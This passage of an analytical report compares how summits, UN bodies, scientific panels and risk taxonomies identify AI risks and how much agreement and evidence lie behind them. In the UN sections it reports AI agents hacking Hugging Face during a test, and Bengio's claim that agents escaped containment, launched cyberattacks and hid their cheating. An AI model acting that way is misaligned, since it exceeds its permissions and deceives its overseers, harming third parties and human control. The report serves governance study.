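Adding concerns and softening verbs can explain why the early lists were broad, but not why the later ones were so short. The need for consensus also lets a single government block a phrase, and the more governments sign, the more likely it is that one will. The most specific description of extreme risks came from 27 countries and the EU, without China. The declaration with 89 endorsers, including China, Russia and the United States, mentioned hardly any risks. Four summits are too few to establish a rule,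 and the hosts' choices also mattered. The French organisers built their summit around public-interest AI, the future of work, innovation and culture, trust, and global governance, so from the start extreme risks had no heading of their own.

### Why the United States and the United Kingdom refused in Paris

The two governments gave very different reasons for refusing. A British government spokesperson said that the statement lacked practical clarity about global governance and did not deal sufficiently with the harder questions of national security. Britain, in other words, wanted more about certain risks. Critics suspected that it was really following the Americans, which Downing Street denied. The complaint was accurate, since cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of control are all missing from the Paris text.

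The United States explained its position mainly through Vice President JD Vance's speech at the summit. Vance said he had come to talk about the opportunities of AI rather than its safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill the industry just as it was taking off. He also objected to foreign governments tightening their rules on American technology companies. Because he opposed the whole approach, adding a paragraph on biological weapons to the declaration would not have answered his objections.

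Some commentators thought the Trump administration, then three weeks in office, also disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" in the title. Vance did not give that as a reason, but the explanation is consistent with both countries later endorsing the New Delhi declaration, which contains neither word. That declaration also has much that an American government opposed to regulation could like, including respect for national sovereignty and "industry-led voluntary measures".

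The United States and Britain also elected new governments between summits. The Biden administration signed for the United States at Bletchley and Seoul, and the British government that declined to sign in Paris was not the one that had hosted the first summit. A change of government may explain why a country signed one list of risks and not the next.

AFP's *UN touts panel for 'human control' of AI as leaders weigh message* (2026) described the promises of the first three summits as vague. In the same report, Niki Iliadis of The Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, defended such texts. The governance of powerful technologies, she said, "typically begins with shared language: what risks matter, what thresholds are unacceptable". That fairly describes what the Seoul ministers were trying to do. The declaration that governments endorsed in New Delhi, where Iliadis was speaking,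 sets out neither the risks that matter nor the thresholds that are unacceptable. The next summit is due in Geneva in the first half of 2027.

### The United Nations takes up the list

In 2026, the risks that had dropped out of the summit texts came up again at the United Nations, where governments made speeches and did not have to agree on every sentence.

The first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all UN member states, took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Much of it concerned the risk that poorer countries will miss out on AI altogether, which the table above leaves out. The two ambassadors who chaired it described this worry to Kawamori in *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of 'catastrophic harm'*. Egriselda López of El Salvador said that some countries were still struggling with connectivity and public infrastructure. Rein Tammsaar of Estonia pointed out that the United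 States and China have nearly all the frontier developers, and that other countries fear they may never catch up. He also warned that AI in the wrong hands could be used for coercion and propaganda.

Other speakers raised their own concerns, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, put the safety of children first. Annalena Baerbock, the president of the General Assembly, spoke about deepfakes (realistic fake images and video) and cited a figure that 96% of them target women and girls. China's representative, Jia Guide, wanted the UN to be the main channel for AI governance. Xinhua's *China calls for bridging AI divides at inaugural UN Global Dialogue* (2026) reported that he also defended what he called digital sovereignty, a country's right to choose its AI products without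 taking sides.

The Security Council, which deals with threats to peace, had different worries. It held its first formal meeting on AI in July 2023, chaired by Britain, and its second in December 2024, chaired by the United States, as Security Council Report's *September 2025 Monthly Forecast* (2025) notes. At a third meeting, in September 2025, members disagreed about whether to govern AI centrally or leave it to national frameworks, according to CADE's *UN Security Council holds high-level debate on artificial intelligence*.

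The subject had become more urgent by the time France convened another session on 23 September 2026. That summer, AI agents had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during an OpenAI test. *World leaders at the UN call to rein in superintelligence race* (Aguirre, 2026) describes the two days before the session. On Monday, the UN's scientific panel warned that safeguards were "unravelling", and 22 countries led by Finland and Norway declared that AI must stay under human control. On Tuesday, President Trump rejected any international scheme to govern AI.

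Bengio told the Council on the Wednesday that the three major threats were catastrophic misuse, concentration of power, and loss of control. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said companies should not build systems without strong evidence that they can be monitored and kept safe. Dario Amodei of Anthropic was most concerned about misuse, including biological weapons, and loss of control. Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026) does not report any of the three mentioning bias, privacy or jobs. Speakers in Geneva, where development and human rights were on the agenda, had concentrated on access, children and deepfakes, so the risks diplomats hear about evidently depend a good deal on the meeting.

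The governments on the Council then disagreed openly, as ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026) reported:

- Britain's foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, said of the executives' warnings, "We cannot ignore them because they are right." He promised to seek a single set of global standards when Britain leads the G20 group of large economies in 2027.
- The French foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, compared AI to atomic energy and said that the international community must now regulate it.
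- Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said that worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development", or to constrain AI with new global structures.
- China's ambassador, Fu Cong, warned against countries forming a technological "clique" and against unnamed powers that seek "digital hegemony". He wanted countries to promote open-source models instead.
- Lewis Brown of Liberia warned that hesitating now could end in catastrophe.

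China is not opposed to international oversight of AI within the UN, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026), while the United States is against new global controls. Yet in both Geneva and New York, the Chinese speakers put most of their emphasis on every country's freedom to choose its technology. The two governments were closer in private. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that they had just held a dialogue on AI, in the same week that Trump was rejecting guardrails in public.

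*The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026), from New York University's Center on International Cooperation, found governments and companies "not in consensus" about the risks, which safeguards are needed, or who should decide on them. The Council session supports the findings about safeguards and who should decide more clearly than the finding about risks. Kratsios said that the worry about loss of control did not justify a pause or new institutions, but he did not call the risk imaginary, so his disagreement was about the response.

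Amodei suggested starting with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons. Nearly every state has already renounced these weapons under the Biological Weapons Convention, so such a ban should be easy to sign. But the convention has no inspectors, and Amodei also wanted states to be able to verify what frontier models can do. That would require letting outsiders examine the models.

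## How do the international scientific panels decide what counts as agreed?

Two international panels assess AI risks for governments, and both can publish without government approval. The *International AI Safety Report* includes a finding if the writers and their chair, Yoshua Bengio, judge that the research supports it. On the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio chairs jointly with Maria Ressa, the 40 members have to settle on one text, though no member has to accept all of it. Both panels follow looser procedures than the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where governments approve the summary line by line and scientists use terms with fixed numerical meanings.

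### How Bengio's team writes the International AI Safety Report

The governments at Bletchley asked for the report in 2023. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe how they made the latest edition:

1. A team of more than 30 people drafts the chapters, under Bengio, two lead writers and the chapter leads.
2. Outside specialists comment on the early drafts.
3. The team combines the drafts and sends the whole text to an Expert Advisory Panel, to 24 senior advisers, and to reviewers from companies and civil society.
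4. The writers consider the comments and make changes "where appropriate".
5. Bengio, who oversees the work from beginning to end, takes ultimate responsibility for the result.

Governments take part mainly through the Expert Advisory Panel. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominate its members, who give only technical feedback. The published list of countries includes China but not the United States. A nominee can object to a sentence, but the writing team has full discretion to keep it. According to a notice at the front, the report does not necessarily represent even the chair's views.

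This arrangement lets the team publish every year and keep findings that a government dislikes. But it also makes the report depend heavily on the judgement of the writers and one chair. Readers can't tell from the words "where appropriate" which objections the writers turned down, or why.

The 2026 edition covers eight kinds of risk in its three categories. Malicious use covers criminal content (such as scams and fake intimate images), manipulation, cyberattacks, and biological and chemical weapons. The malfunctions are unreliable systems and loss of control. The systemic risks are effects on the labour market and on human autonomy.

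A risk can drop off a panel's list without anyone having disputed it. The newer edition omits bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage, which the 2025 edition covered, because the team narrowed the scope to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities. Bengio explains in the foreword that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other bodies, including the UN panel, could cover the rest.

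All three editions record differing views, including the first section's examples on certain malicious uses (2024), loss of control (2025) and jobs (2026). They usually attribute a view to "some" experts without saying how many, so readers can't tell whether two people hold it or half the field does.

Panels also deal with disagreement by writing statements broad enough for everyone to accept. In their summary, Bengio and colleagues call it plausible that AI progress between now and 2030 will slow or plateau, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. Hardly anyone could object, because that range covers almost every possibility. To be more specific, the team added scenarios and forecasts based on research by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and the Forecasting Research Institute.

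### How 40 people agreed on the UN report

Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) traces the UN panel to a 2024 proposal by an advisory body to the Secretary-General. The General Assembly created the panel in August 2025 and appointed its members in February 2026. They come from 37 countries and serve in a personal capacity, so the two Chinese and two American members do not represent their governments. The Assembly limited the panel to non-military AI.

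Bengio explained the panel's working method to governments in June, in the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026). The members divided the subject into seven themes, from AI science to child safety, and each member chose a working group. A volunteer kept each group on schedule but had no extra say over the text. Any member could read another group's drafts and attend its meetings, and the whole panel met weekly. After a gathering in Madrid in April, volunteers from all seven groups formed a smaller team to make urgent editorial decisions. Its meetings were also open to any member.

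The UN panel's members wrote the preliminary report in about a month and a half, Ressa told reporters when it came out on 1 July. UN officials give administrative and other support but do not direct the scientific work or approve the findings. Bengio said in June that the panel might set up a way to consult outside experts, which suggests that the preliminary report did not get the kind of outside review that the *International AI Safety Report* receives. The first full report is due in 2027.

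The members state in a disclaimer that the United Nations report represents "a broad consensus" and that no member is expected to endorse every point. They affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement with the findings", presumably meaning "unanimous". The disclaimer does not name anyone who objected.

Ressa went further at the July press conference, saying that everything in the report had cleared a high bar and that it was "the minimum we all agree on", according to the United Nations transcript. That can't be literally true of every sentence if members were free to reject some of them. The disclaimer is a safer guide to what the members agreed on, because they published it together.

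She also called the report "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", both to governments in June and to reporters in July. She reasoned that 40 scientists who must agree "build toward the center", since the most contested findings need the most evidence and negotiation. This is persuasive for members who are more worried than the report suggests, but for any member who thinks the risks are exaggerated, the same text may be nearer the ceiling.

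Ressa was surprised by how little nationality mattered. She said scientists from every region had looked at the evidence and "arrived at the same place" on the overwhelming majority of issues. Fudan University also praised the members for reaching so much agreement in so short a time. The speed is impressive but hard to interpret, because the members set out to cover only some of the most pressing risks, and a group in a hurry can leave out a question it cannot settle.

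They were open about much of what they could not settle. The report lists seven examples of areas where they cannot yet draw confident scientific conclusions:

- **Productivity:** whether time saved on individual tasks will add up to growth across the economy.
- **Jobs:** what shape the effects on the labour market will take.
- **Chemical and biological misuse:** how large the danger from non-state groups is, and under what conditions it could lead to a deliberate pandemic.
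- **Environment:** how much energy, water and material AI uses over its whole life cycle, since nobody measures this in a standard way.
- **Supply chain:** what effects AI has along the way from mining to the disposal of hardware.
- **Governance:** whether existing rules and voluntary commitments work.
- **People and societies:** how individual conversations with AI add up to changes in culture, civic life or trust.

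Job loss and biological weapons are on this list, although they are among the risks that other panels and open letters name most often. The members agree that studies show AI is lowering the expertise someone needs to develop and use engineered pathogens, but they don't know by how much.

The members had also not settled the question of loss of control, which is not one of the seven examples. They returned to it on 21 September in a brief on that summer's break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. The web page for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, states that the members did not estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. The press release, the panel's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), adds that they did not take this uncertainty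 as evidence that AI would stay controllable.

The brief also records a dispute about whether AI could cause human extinction, which some experts consider plausible and others dismiss as "highly unlikely". In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) objected that presenting both views only looked neutral. They argued that the panel had chosen a case that suited a story about uncontrollable machines, when the real failure was a company's poor security and oversight. They thought legal liability for corporate misbehaviour was reason enough to act, without appealing to a contested catastrophe. They also complained of the panel's "structural opacity".

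Tucker and colleagues are right that a panel can describe a disagreement fairly and still influence readers by its choice of subject. Forty people's agreement on every sentence about loss of control doesn't show whether they would have agreed to study child safety first. But the charge that the panel ignored the company's part in the incident is overstated. The press release calls neglect of basic cybersecurity the incident's immediate lesson, and a passage that Tucker and colleagues quote attributes the agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices".

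### What the climate panel does differently

AFP described the UN's newly appointed AI panel as aiming to be for AI what the IPCC is for the climate (*UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI*, SpaceDaily, 2026). Both bodies have a rule that their reports should be relevant to policy without prescribing it, but they handle agreement very differently.

| | *International AI Safety Report* | UN panel on AI | IPCC |
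|---|---|---|---|
| Role of governments | Nominate advisers who comment | Appoint the members | Nominate authors, comment on drafts, approve the summary |
| Who settles the wording | Writing team and chair | The 40 members | Authors for the chapters; governments and authors together for the summary |
| Outside review | Specialists, companies, civil society | Under consideration | Experts and governments, with comments and replies published |
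| Uncertainty in the summary | Ordinary words | Ordinary words | Defined terms |
| Time taken | About a year | Five months from appointment | Five to seven years for a full cycle |

IPCC scientists write long chapters, which governments accept as a whole. Governments approve only the short summary for policymakers line by line, and the authors stay in the room to check that each sentence still matches the chapters. Delegations can therefore soften the summary's wording but can't add findings that aren't in the chapters.

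In return, a government that has approved a sentence can't easily dismiss it later as the opinion of some scientists. No government has approved the AI reports in this way. Britain's AI minister wrote in a foreword to the 2026 *International AI Safety Report* that it would be showcased at the summit in New Delhi. The declaration from that summit does not contain the word "risk", and governments could leave it out without retracting anything because they had not accepted the report's findings.

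Bengio does not want the AI panel to follow the IPCC's procedure. At the July press conference, he said that mixing truth with preferences distorts the truth. His example was the "political wrangling" over the IPCC's summary, and he said people who had seen it advised the UN to keep science and policy apart. The AI panel therefore reports on the evidence, and governments discuss what to do about it in the Global Dialogue. He added that the panel's work would become very politicised if it made recommendations.

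A reporter from AFP objected that climate scientists had spent decades explaining the science and it hadn't worked. Ressa answered that policy fails when it waits for evidence and also when it acts without any. She thought people could use a report without prescriptions "in Washington and Beijing and Manila". That is an advantage, but governments can agree that a report is useful and still disagree about what to do with it.

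Scientists could adopt the IPCC's defined terms without giving governments a vote. In an IPCC report, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. Authors also rate their confidence in a finding, from very low to very high, based on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. By contrast, the summary of the UN report warns that the gap between AI's capabilities and the management of its risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", without assigning a probability to "may".

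Words like "may" make agreement easier. Ahmed, Berg and Costa, the invented experts from the first section, put the chance of serious harm from loss of control at 1%, 40% and 4%. All three could sign a sentence saying it "may" happen. On the IPCC's scale, Ahmed and Costa would have to call it "very unlikely" (10% or less) and Berg "about as likely as not" (33–66%). They would then have to resolve their disagreement or report it.

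The UN's AI panel could have attached a confidence rating to each finding. Readers could then have seen that its members were surer about, say, the spread of AI-made sexual abuse images than about the danger of a deliberate pandemic. Defined terms would still not have let the panel say how likely loss of control is. IPCC authors are supposed to give a probability only when the evidence is good enough, and the AI panel's members wrote that no reliable estimate of the worst outcomes exists.

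### "Imminent" danger and "apocalyptic" talk

In September 2026 the panel's members made public statements that conflict much less than they seem to. *UN AI experts warn against 'apocalyptic' rhetoric on risks* (2026), an AFP story in New Vision, reports that several members criticised the language some people in the industry were using about AI. Two days later Bengio told the Security Council that "the dangers are real and imminent".

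Joëlle Barral, a panel member and an executive at Google DeepMind, made the criticism at an event in New York on Monday 21 September, the day the panel published its brief. AFP had asked about recent statements by people who had left AI companies, including Jacob Coxon, formerly of Anthropic, who had said that the people who build AI think it "could kill us all" before the end of the decade. Barral replied that scientists should invest in understanding what they know and what they don't, and that "investing in fear is not that helpful". She spoke before Bengio gave his speech, so she was not responding to him. In the remarks AFP quoted, she did not say that the risks were small.

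Ressa objected to treating the debate as a choice between "the killer robots are coming" and the view that AI risk "doesn't really matter", and said the truth was "far more nuanced". In July, though, she had said that the risks to "our species" were too high.

Bengio, who spoke at the same event, largely agreed with them. He said it was important to separate what scientists know from what they can only "plausibly extrapolate", where experts still disagree. He said the trouble with shouting is that "someone else can also shout very loudly". He wanted a rational global discussion that covered both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks.

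Yoshua Bengio spoke to the Security Council on the Wednesday. *UN Security Council hears AI lab chiefs on loss-of-control risk* (Stanciuc, 2026) identified him as co-chair of the UN panel. According to the text on his website, *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, he told ambassadors that AI agents had escaped containment, launched coordinated cyberattacks and hidden their cheating. He said many independent experts had validated this, and he warned of real and imminent dangers. He then called the future "uncertain and debated" but the severity of the risks "extraordinary".

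Whether this goes beyond the panel's findings depends on what Bengio meant by "the dangers". If he meant agents that break their instructions and attack other people's computers, "imminent" is an understatement, because the brief describes agents doing that between May and July. If he meant a catastrophic loss of control, he went further than the brief, which gives no probability or date for one. He said this right after describing the agents' behaviour, which favours the first meaning. But he also told the Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that a few companies and countries were taking reckless risks "with humanity's fate", so ambassadors could easily have heard the second.

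In July he had been more careful about timing. He told reporters that some people in AI companies thought AI might be designing its own successors within 18 months to two years, but that he was "agnostic" and could not predict the timing.

Bengio's speech departs more clearly from the panel's work where he asks governments to license frontier AI as they license medicines and aircraft, and to require liability insurance. In the brief, the panel's members reviewed practices from aviation, nuclear power and cybersecurity as options and made no recommendations. Bengio was free to go further, since members serve in a personal capacity, and he had said in July that he and Ressa both take part in policy debates outside the panel. But he had also said that mixing evidence with preferences distorts the truth, and in his short New York speech he presented the panel's evidence and his own preferences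 without distinguishing them.

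## Do the published risk lists contain the same risks?

Published lists of AI risks only partly overlap. In the largest comparison so far, the average list covered 8 of 24 kinds of risk, and even the most common kind was missing from more than a third of the lists. Official lists agree most on weapons and cyberattacks. They differ widely on social harms, and one of the best known leaves out loss of control.

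### How researchers compared 74 lists

*The AI risk repository*, the MIT database whose starting framework was a later version of the DeepMind taxonomy, compares the published lists. Peter Slattery and nine colleagues described the results in the journal *Patterns* in March 2026. They looked for works in English that classify AI risks in general, excluding those about a single industry or type of risk. They screened nearly 8,000 records, read 91 works in full and kept 43. Recommendations from other experts had brought the total to 74 by December 2025.

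The team copied every risk from these works, keeping the original wording where possible, and collected 1,725 entries. They then tried to sort the entries into the taxonomy's six areas and changed the scheme where entries did not fit. The entries that did not fit were most often about failures and unsafe behaviour of AI systems, security vulnerabilities, and competition between developers. The final scheme has seven domains, divided into 24 subdomains, and the team could place 87% of the entries in it.

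| Domain | Lists that cover it | Most common subdomain |
|---|---|---|
| AI system safety, failures and limitations | 78% | Lack of capability or robustness, 56% |
| Socioeconomic and environmental harms | 77% | Inequality and poorer employment, 44% |
| Malicious actors and misuse | 73% | Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm, 60% |
| Discrimination and toxicity | 70% | Unfair discrimination, 63% |
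| Privacy and security | 67% | Loss of privacy, 56% |
| Human-computer interaction | 52% | Loss of human agency, 34% |
| Misinformation | 47% | False or misleading information, 37% |

About half of the lists (49%) include AI that pursues its own goals in conflict with human goals, the subdomain closest to loss of control. Environmental harm appears in 38%. Only 7% mention risks that arise when many AI agents interact, and 3% mention the welfare of AI systems.

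A risk can be missing from most lists without being disputed. Most of the lists concern language models, and many date from before agents were in wide use, so their writers had little reason to consider what agents might do to one another. The percentages don't measure how likely or severe a risk is, which Slattery and colleagues did not try to record.

### Four lists side by side

*Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2024), a voluntary guide for organisations from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists 12 risks of generative AI. NIST included only risks with some existing evidence and excluded "speculative risks" from more advanced future systems, so loss of control is not on the list. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons are on it, although the studies NIST cited had found that chatbots were little more help than a search engine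 in planning a biological attack.

The EU's 2025 Code of Practice for general-purpose AI offers makers of the most capable models a way to comply with EU law. According to CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, companies that follow it must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. They must also look for other risks that the EU defines as systemic. ALLAI (2025), a Dutch organisation that works on responsible AI, notes that these include risks to public health, fundamental rights and the well-being of society.

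China's cybersecurity standards committee, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework* in 2024. Slattery and colleagues found 15 of their 24 risk subdomains in a TC260 document from that year, compared with 10 in NIST's. Those 15 include discrimination, disinformation, employment, weapons and loss of control. Version 2.0 of the framework, from September 2025, covers a similarly broad range and adds AI's strain on resources and people's dependence on humanlike chatbots.

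The leading companies' safety frameworks are much narrower. In 2025, OpenAI's framework tracked the risks of biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement. Anthropic set thresholds for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons and for automated AI research, and kept cyberattacks under review. Google DeepMind covered all of these and added harmful manipulation in September 2025.

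In the table, "named" means that a document lists the risk separately. The Chinese column uses Slattery and colleagues' coding, with additions from version 2.0.

| Risk | NIST | EU Code | China | Companies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN weapons | Named | Named | Named | Named |
| Cyberattacks | Named | Named | Named | Named by most |
| Loss of control | Absent | Named | Named | In part |
| Disinformation or manipulation | Named | Named | Named | Google DeepMind only |
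| Bias | Named | Not named | Named | Absent |
| Privacy | Named | Not named | Named | Absent |
| Job loss | In a footnote | Not named | Named | Absent |
| Environment | Named | Not named | Named in 2025 | Absent |
| Copyright | Named | Not named | Absent | Absent |

All four columns include CBRN weapons and, with Anthropic's reservation, cyberattacks. Only NIST lists copyright separately, and only the companies set separate thresholds for automated AI research. Companies may still address risks that are missing from the last column. The frameworks in that column deal with catastrophic harm, and companies handle matters such as privacy and hateful content under other policies.

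### Why lists with duties attached are shorter

The broad lists in this comparison are voluntary guides for almost anyone who builds or uses AI. The short ones are for developers of frontier models, and specify what to test for and sometimes when to hold a model back.

The EU's list of risks shrank as the duties became more definite. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110*, part of the law's explanatory preamble, lists bias and disinformation alongside CBRN weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. The compulsory list in the second draft of the Code still had five risks, including large-scale illegal discrimination, according to MediaLaws' *AI Code of Practice 2nd draft analysis*. The final version has four and omits discrimination. A company might still have to consider discrimination as a threat to fundamental rights, but only if it first judged the risk to be systemic.

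The legal definition explains much of this. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the chairs who led the drafting stressed that a systemic risk must be specific to capabilities at or beyond those of the most advanced models. They expected the duties to apply to only about 5 to 15 companies. Discrimination is hard to fit into this definition, even if it hurts many people, because a simple program for sorting job applications can discriminate too. Ease of testing probably also matters. A developer can test a model's knowledge of viruses before release, but job losses depend on what thousands of employers do afterwards.

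So the pattern holds, with two qualifications. A broad list can leave out risks that appear on the short ones, as NIST's does with loss of control. Social harms can also trigger legal duties, though often under other rules. For example, the law firm DLA Piper (2026) describes a separate EU code on labelling deepfakes, which is meant to deal with impersonation, misinformation and fraud.

### What "disinformation" covers

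Most people use "disinformation" for falsehoods spread on purpose and "misinformation" for falsehoods spread by mistake. The lists differ in how they separate the two.

In one invented case, someone makes an AI video of a mayor announcing that tomorrow's local election has been cancelled, and circulates it in a town of 5,000 people. In another invented case, a popular chatbot accidentally gives a million voters the wrong polling date.

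NIST would put the video under "information integrity", which covers both deliberate and accidental falsehoods. It would put the chatbot's error under "confabulation", which means false content that a model produces with confidence. Once people passed the error on, it could also count under "information integrity".

Neither case clearly counts as harmful manipulation under the EU Code. Its definition, as quoted by the European Partnership for Democracy (2025), concerns the "strategic distortion of human behaviour or beliefs", aimed either at very many people or at people who make major decisions. The mayor's town is too small, and the chatbot's mistake is not strategic. A campaign that swayed millions of voters with selected true facts might qualify, because the definition includes persuasion and personalised targeting as well as deception. The Code's second draft had given large-scale election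 interference as an example. The Partnership asked for the Code to spell out election threats, including fake election content and synthetic voice calls that discourage people from voting.

The labelling code covers the video but not the chatbot's mistake. It defines a deepfake as images, audio or video made or altered by AI that resemble existing people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The definition does not mention audience size.

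OpenAI tracked persuasion in its first framework and dropped it in April 2025, five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation to its own. Neither of the invented cases would cause nearly as much harm as such frameworks are meant to address.

In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change from *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023), the parent document of NIST's 2024 guide. NIST (2026) included the instruction in a March presentation on its AI work, and a revision is under way. If NIST follows the instruction, misinformation will be dropped from an official list of risks because the government changed, regardless of the evidence about it.

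Slattery and colleagues divide the subject into three subdomains. The first covers false information that AI produces by accident. The second covers the loss of a shared sense of reality, as people see only what suits their existing beliefs. The third combines deliberate disinformation with surveillance and censorship, so it could include both a government's concern about foreign propaganda and a campaigner's concern about that government's censors. By their coding, roughly two-thirds of the lists include at least one of the three subdomains, but only a handful include them all.

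### How categories create agreement

Comparing lists requires deciding which entries count as the same, and broad categories produce more matches. The NIST and TC260 documents each cover all seven domains, so they look identical at that level. But they share only seven of the 24 subdomains. One covers 10 subdomains and the other 15, and two lists of those lengths drawn at random would share about six (10 × 15 ÷ 24 = 6.25).

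For example, NIST's list counts as covering the AI system safety domain because of an entry that the coders classed as a lack of transparency. TC260's list counts partly because it includes AI that pursues its own goals. Someone who looked only at the domains would conclude that both institutions had listed the same danger.

Even lists that share a subdomain can contain very different risks. One subdomain, which appears in 60% of the lists, covers cyberattacks, autonomous weapons and biological weapons. The DeepMind taxonomy of 2021 is counted in that 60%, although the only weapons it includes are cyberweapons. The figure therefore doesn't show how many lists include biological weapons.

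The coding can also make lists look more different than they are, because the team put each entry in the single subdomain that fitted best. NIST's entry on information security covers both attacks that use AI and attacks on AI systems, but the team coded it only as the first. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey that uses the same 24 subdomains, acknowledges that an AI helping to make a bioweapon "plausibly belongs in both" the weapons category and the dangerous capabilities category. One reviewer coded each risk, discussing cases with the team where necessary, and nobody has formally tested whether outsiders would sort the risks the same way. Small differences between the percentages shouldn't carry much weight.

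### When lists copy one another

Suppose ten experts each have a 20% chance of wrongly putting a particular harmless thing on their list of dangers. If they work independently, the chance that all ten make this mistake is about one in ten million. If nine of them copy the first, the chance is 20%. Readers of the ten lists would see unanimous agreement in either case.

The published lists are less independent of each other than their number suggests. The EU's recital attributes its list to what "international approaches have so far identified", and it repeats word for word the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about "unintended issues of control". NIST cites the 2021, 2022 and 2023 versions of the DeepMind taxonomy, and suggests a grouping of its risks taken partly from the interim report of Bengio's panel.

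Slattery and colleagues count all of these versions separately, along with NIST's guide. They also count two reports led by Bengio, from 2024 and 2025, which share 10 of their 11 subdomains. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) has the widest coverage, at 20 of the 24 subdomains, and says that the work it most closely resembles is the Repository. Its breadth makes it useful as a checklist, but it is hardly independent support for the Repository's categories.

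Company frameworks may become more alike for the same reason. *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for developers from the evaluation group METR, draws mainly on the EU Code and secondarily on a summary of what existing company policies have in common. The companies had already given feedback to the Code's drafters. A developer that adopted the template would match both the regulator and its competitors without reexamining any of the risks.

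Copying doesn't make a list wrong. Specialists usually borrow an entry because they think it belongs there, and starting from earlier work helps them avoid missing obvious risks. But removing an entry normally takes a decision, while repeating one takes little thought, so two omissions are better evidence of what the institutions were willing to endorse than another mention of "cyberattacks" would be. NIST's staff had read the interim report, which discusses loss of control, but they left that risk out and kept to risks with an existing evidence base. The EU Code's compulsory list included discrimination until the drafters removed it.

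## For which risks is the agreement backed by evidence of harm?

Experts have the strongest evidence of harm for sexual deepfakes and AI-made child abuse material, because researchers have surveyed victims and counted images. They have the least evidence for AI-assisted biological weapons and a catastrophic loss of control, since nobody has documented a case of either. For job loss and disinformation, they have plenty of data but disagree about what it means.

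Evidence about a risk can take several forms. Researchers can measure harm across a population, for example by asking thousands of people whether anyone has faked a sexual image of them. They can document incidents, which proves that a harm happens but not how often. They can also run laboratory tests on people or AI systems, or argue from what future systems will probably be able to do. Such an argument may be right even if nobody has been hurt yet, so weak evidence for a risk doesn't prove that the risk is small. The United Nations report describes an "evidence dilemma", in which governments need evidence to act but may get it too late.

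The two main assessments differ in scope. Bengio and colleagues used research published before December 2025 and left out bias, while the United Nations report includes bias and events up to mid-2026. The UN report also cites the earlier one several times, so where they agree, their findings are not always independent.

### Sexual images and fraud

In a survey of more than 16,000 people in ten countries, cited by Bengio and colleagues, 2.2% said that someone had made fake intimate images of them without their consent. At that rate, a country with 50 million adults would have over a million victims. A survey can also miss victims who don't know that such images of them exist.

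The United Nations report estimates that 1.2 million children in 11 countries of the global South have had their pictures turned into sexualised deepfakes. It adds that the Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes abuse images, assessed more than 8,000 AI-generated abuse images and videos in 2025. The panel says this material is growing exponentially, although the foundation's count covers only one year.

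People sometimes mix up these statistics. Annalena Baerbock told the Geneva meeting that 96% of deepfakes target women and girls, but in the report by Bengio and colleagues, 96% is the share of deepfake videos that are pornographic. The United Nations report puts the share that target women and girls at 99%. Nobody seriously disputes that most victims are women and girls, but it is unclear how common some forms of abuse are. Bengio and colleagues found little expert consensus about AI-enabled extortion or abuse images in schools.

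The best evidence of harm from AI-assisted fraud is individual cases. Company executives have sent millions to criminals who used cloned voices or faked video, and ordinary people have paid scammers posing as relatives. In one experiment that Bengio and colleagues cite, listeners mistook a cloned voice for the real speaker 80% of the time. Bengio and colleagues also judged that AI had very likely contributed to a recent rise in phishing and identity-based attacks. But victims are often too embarrassed to report a fraud, and neither panel estimates how much money AI-assisted fraud has cost.

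### Discrimination and language

According to the United Nations report, evidence is growing that poorly designed or tested AI contributes to discrimination, often against women, children and racial minorities. But the panel does not say how many people have lost a job or a loan this way, and the papers it cites there are mostly about how to detect or reduce bias. The lack of figures is surprising because discrimination is the most common entry on published risk lists. It partly reflects the scope of the two reports and does not mean the wider research is thin.

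The panel has more specific evidence that AI works worse in some languages. Machine translation into Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, has turned "smallpox" into "syphilis" and "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides". An AI health assistant built into a national app was right in 93% of its first assessments of patients, compared with 85% for a similar foreign product. Models also produce unsafe answers more readily in languages with little training data.

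These are measurements of errors rather than injuries. The panel's members reasonably call the mistranslations potentially life-threatening, but they do not describe a patient hurt by one. They also cite recent studies indicating that the gap between dominant and neglected languages is not narrowing.

### Persuasion and disinformation

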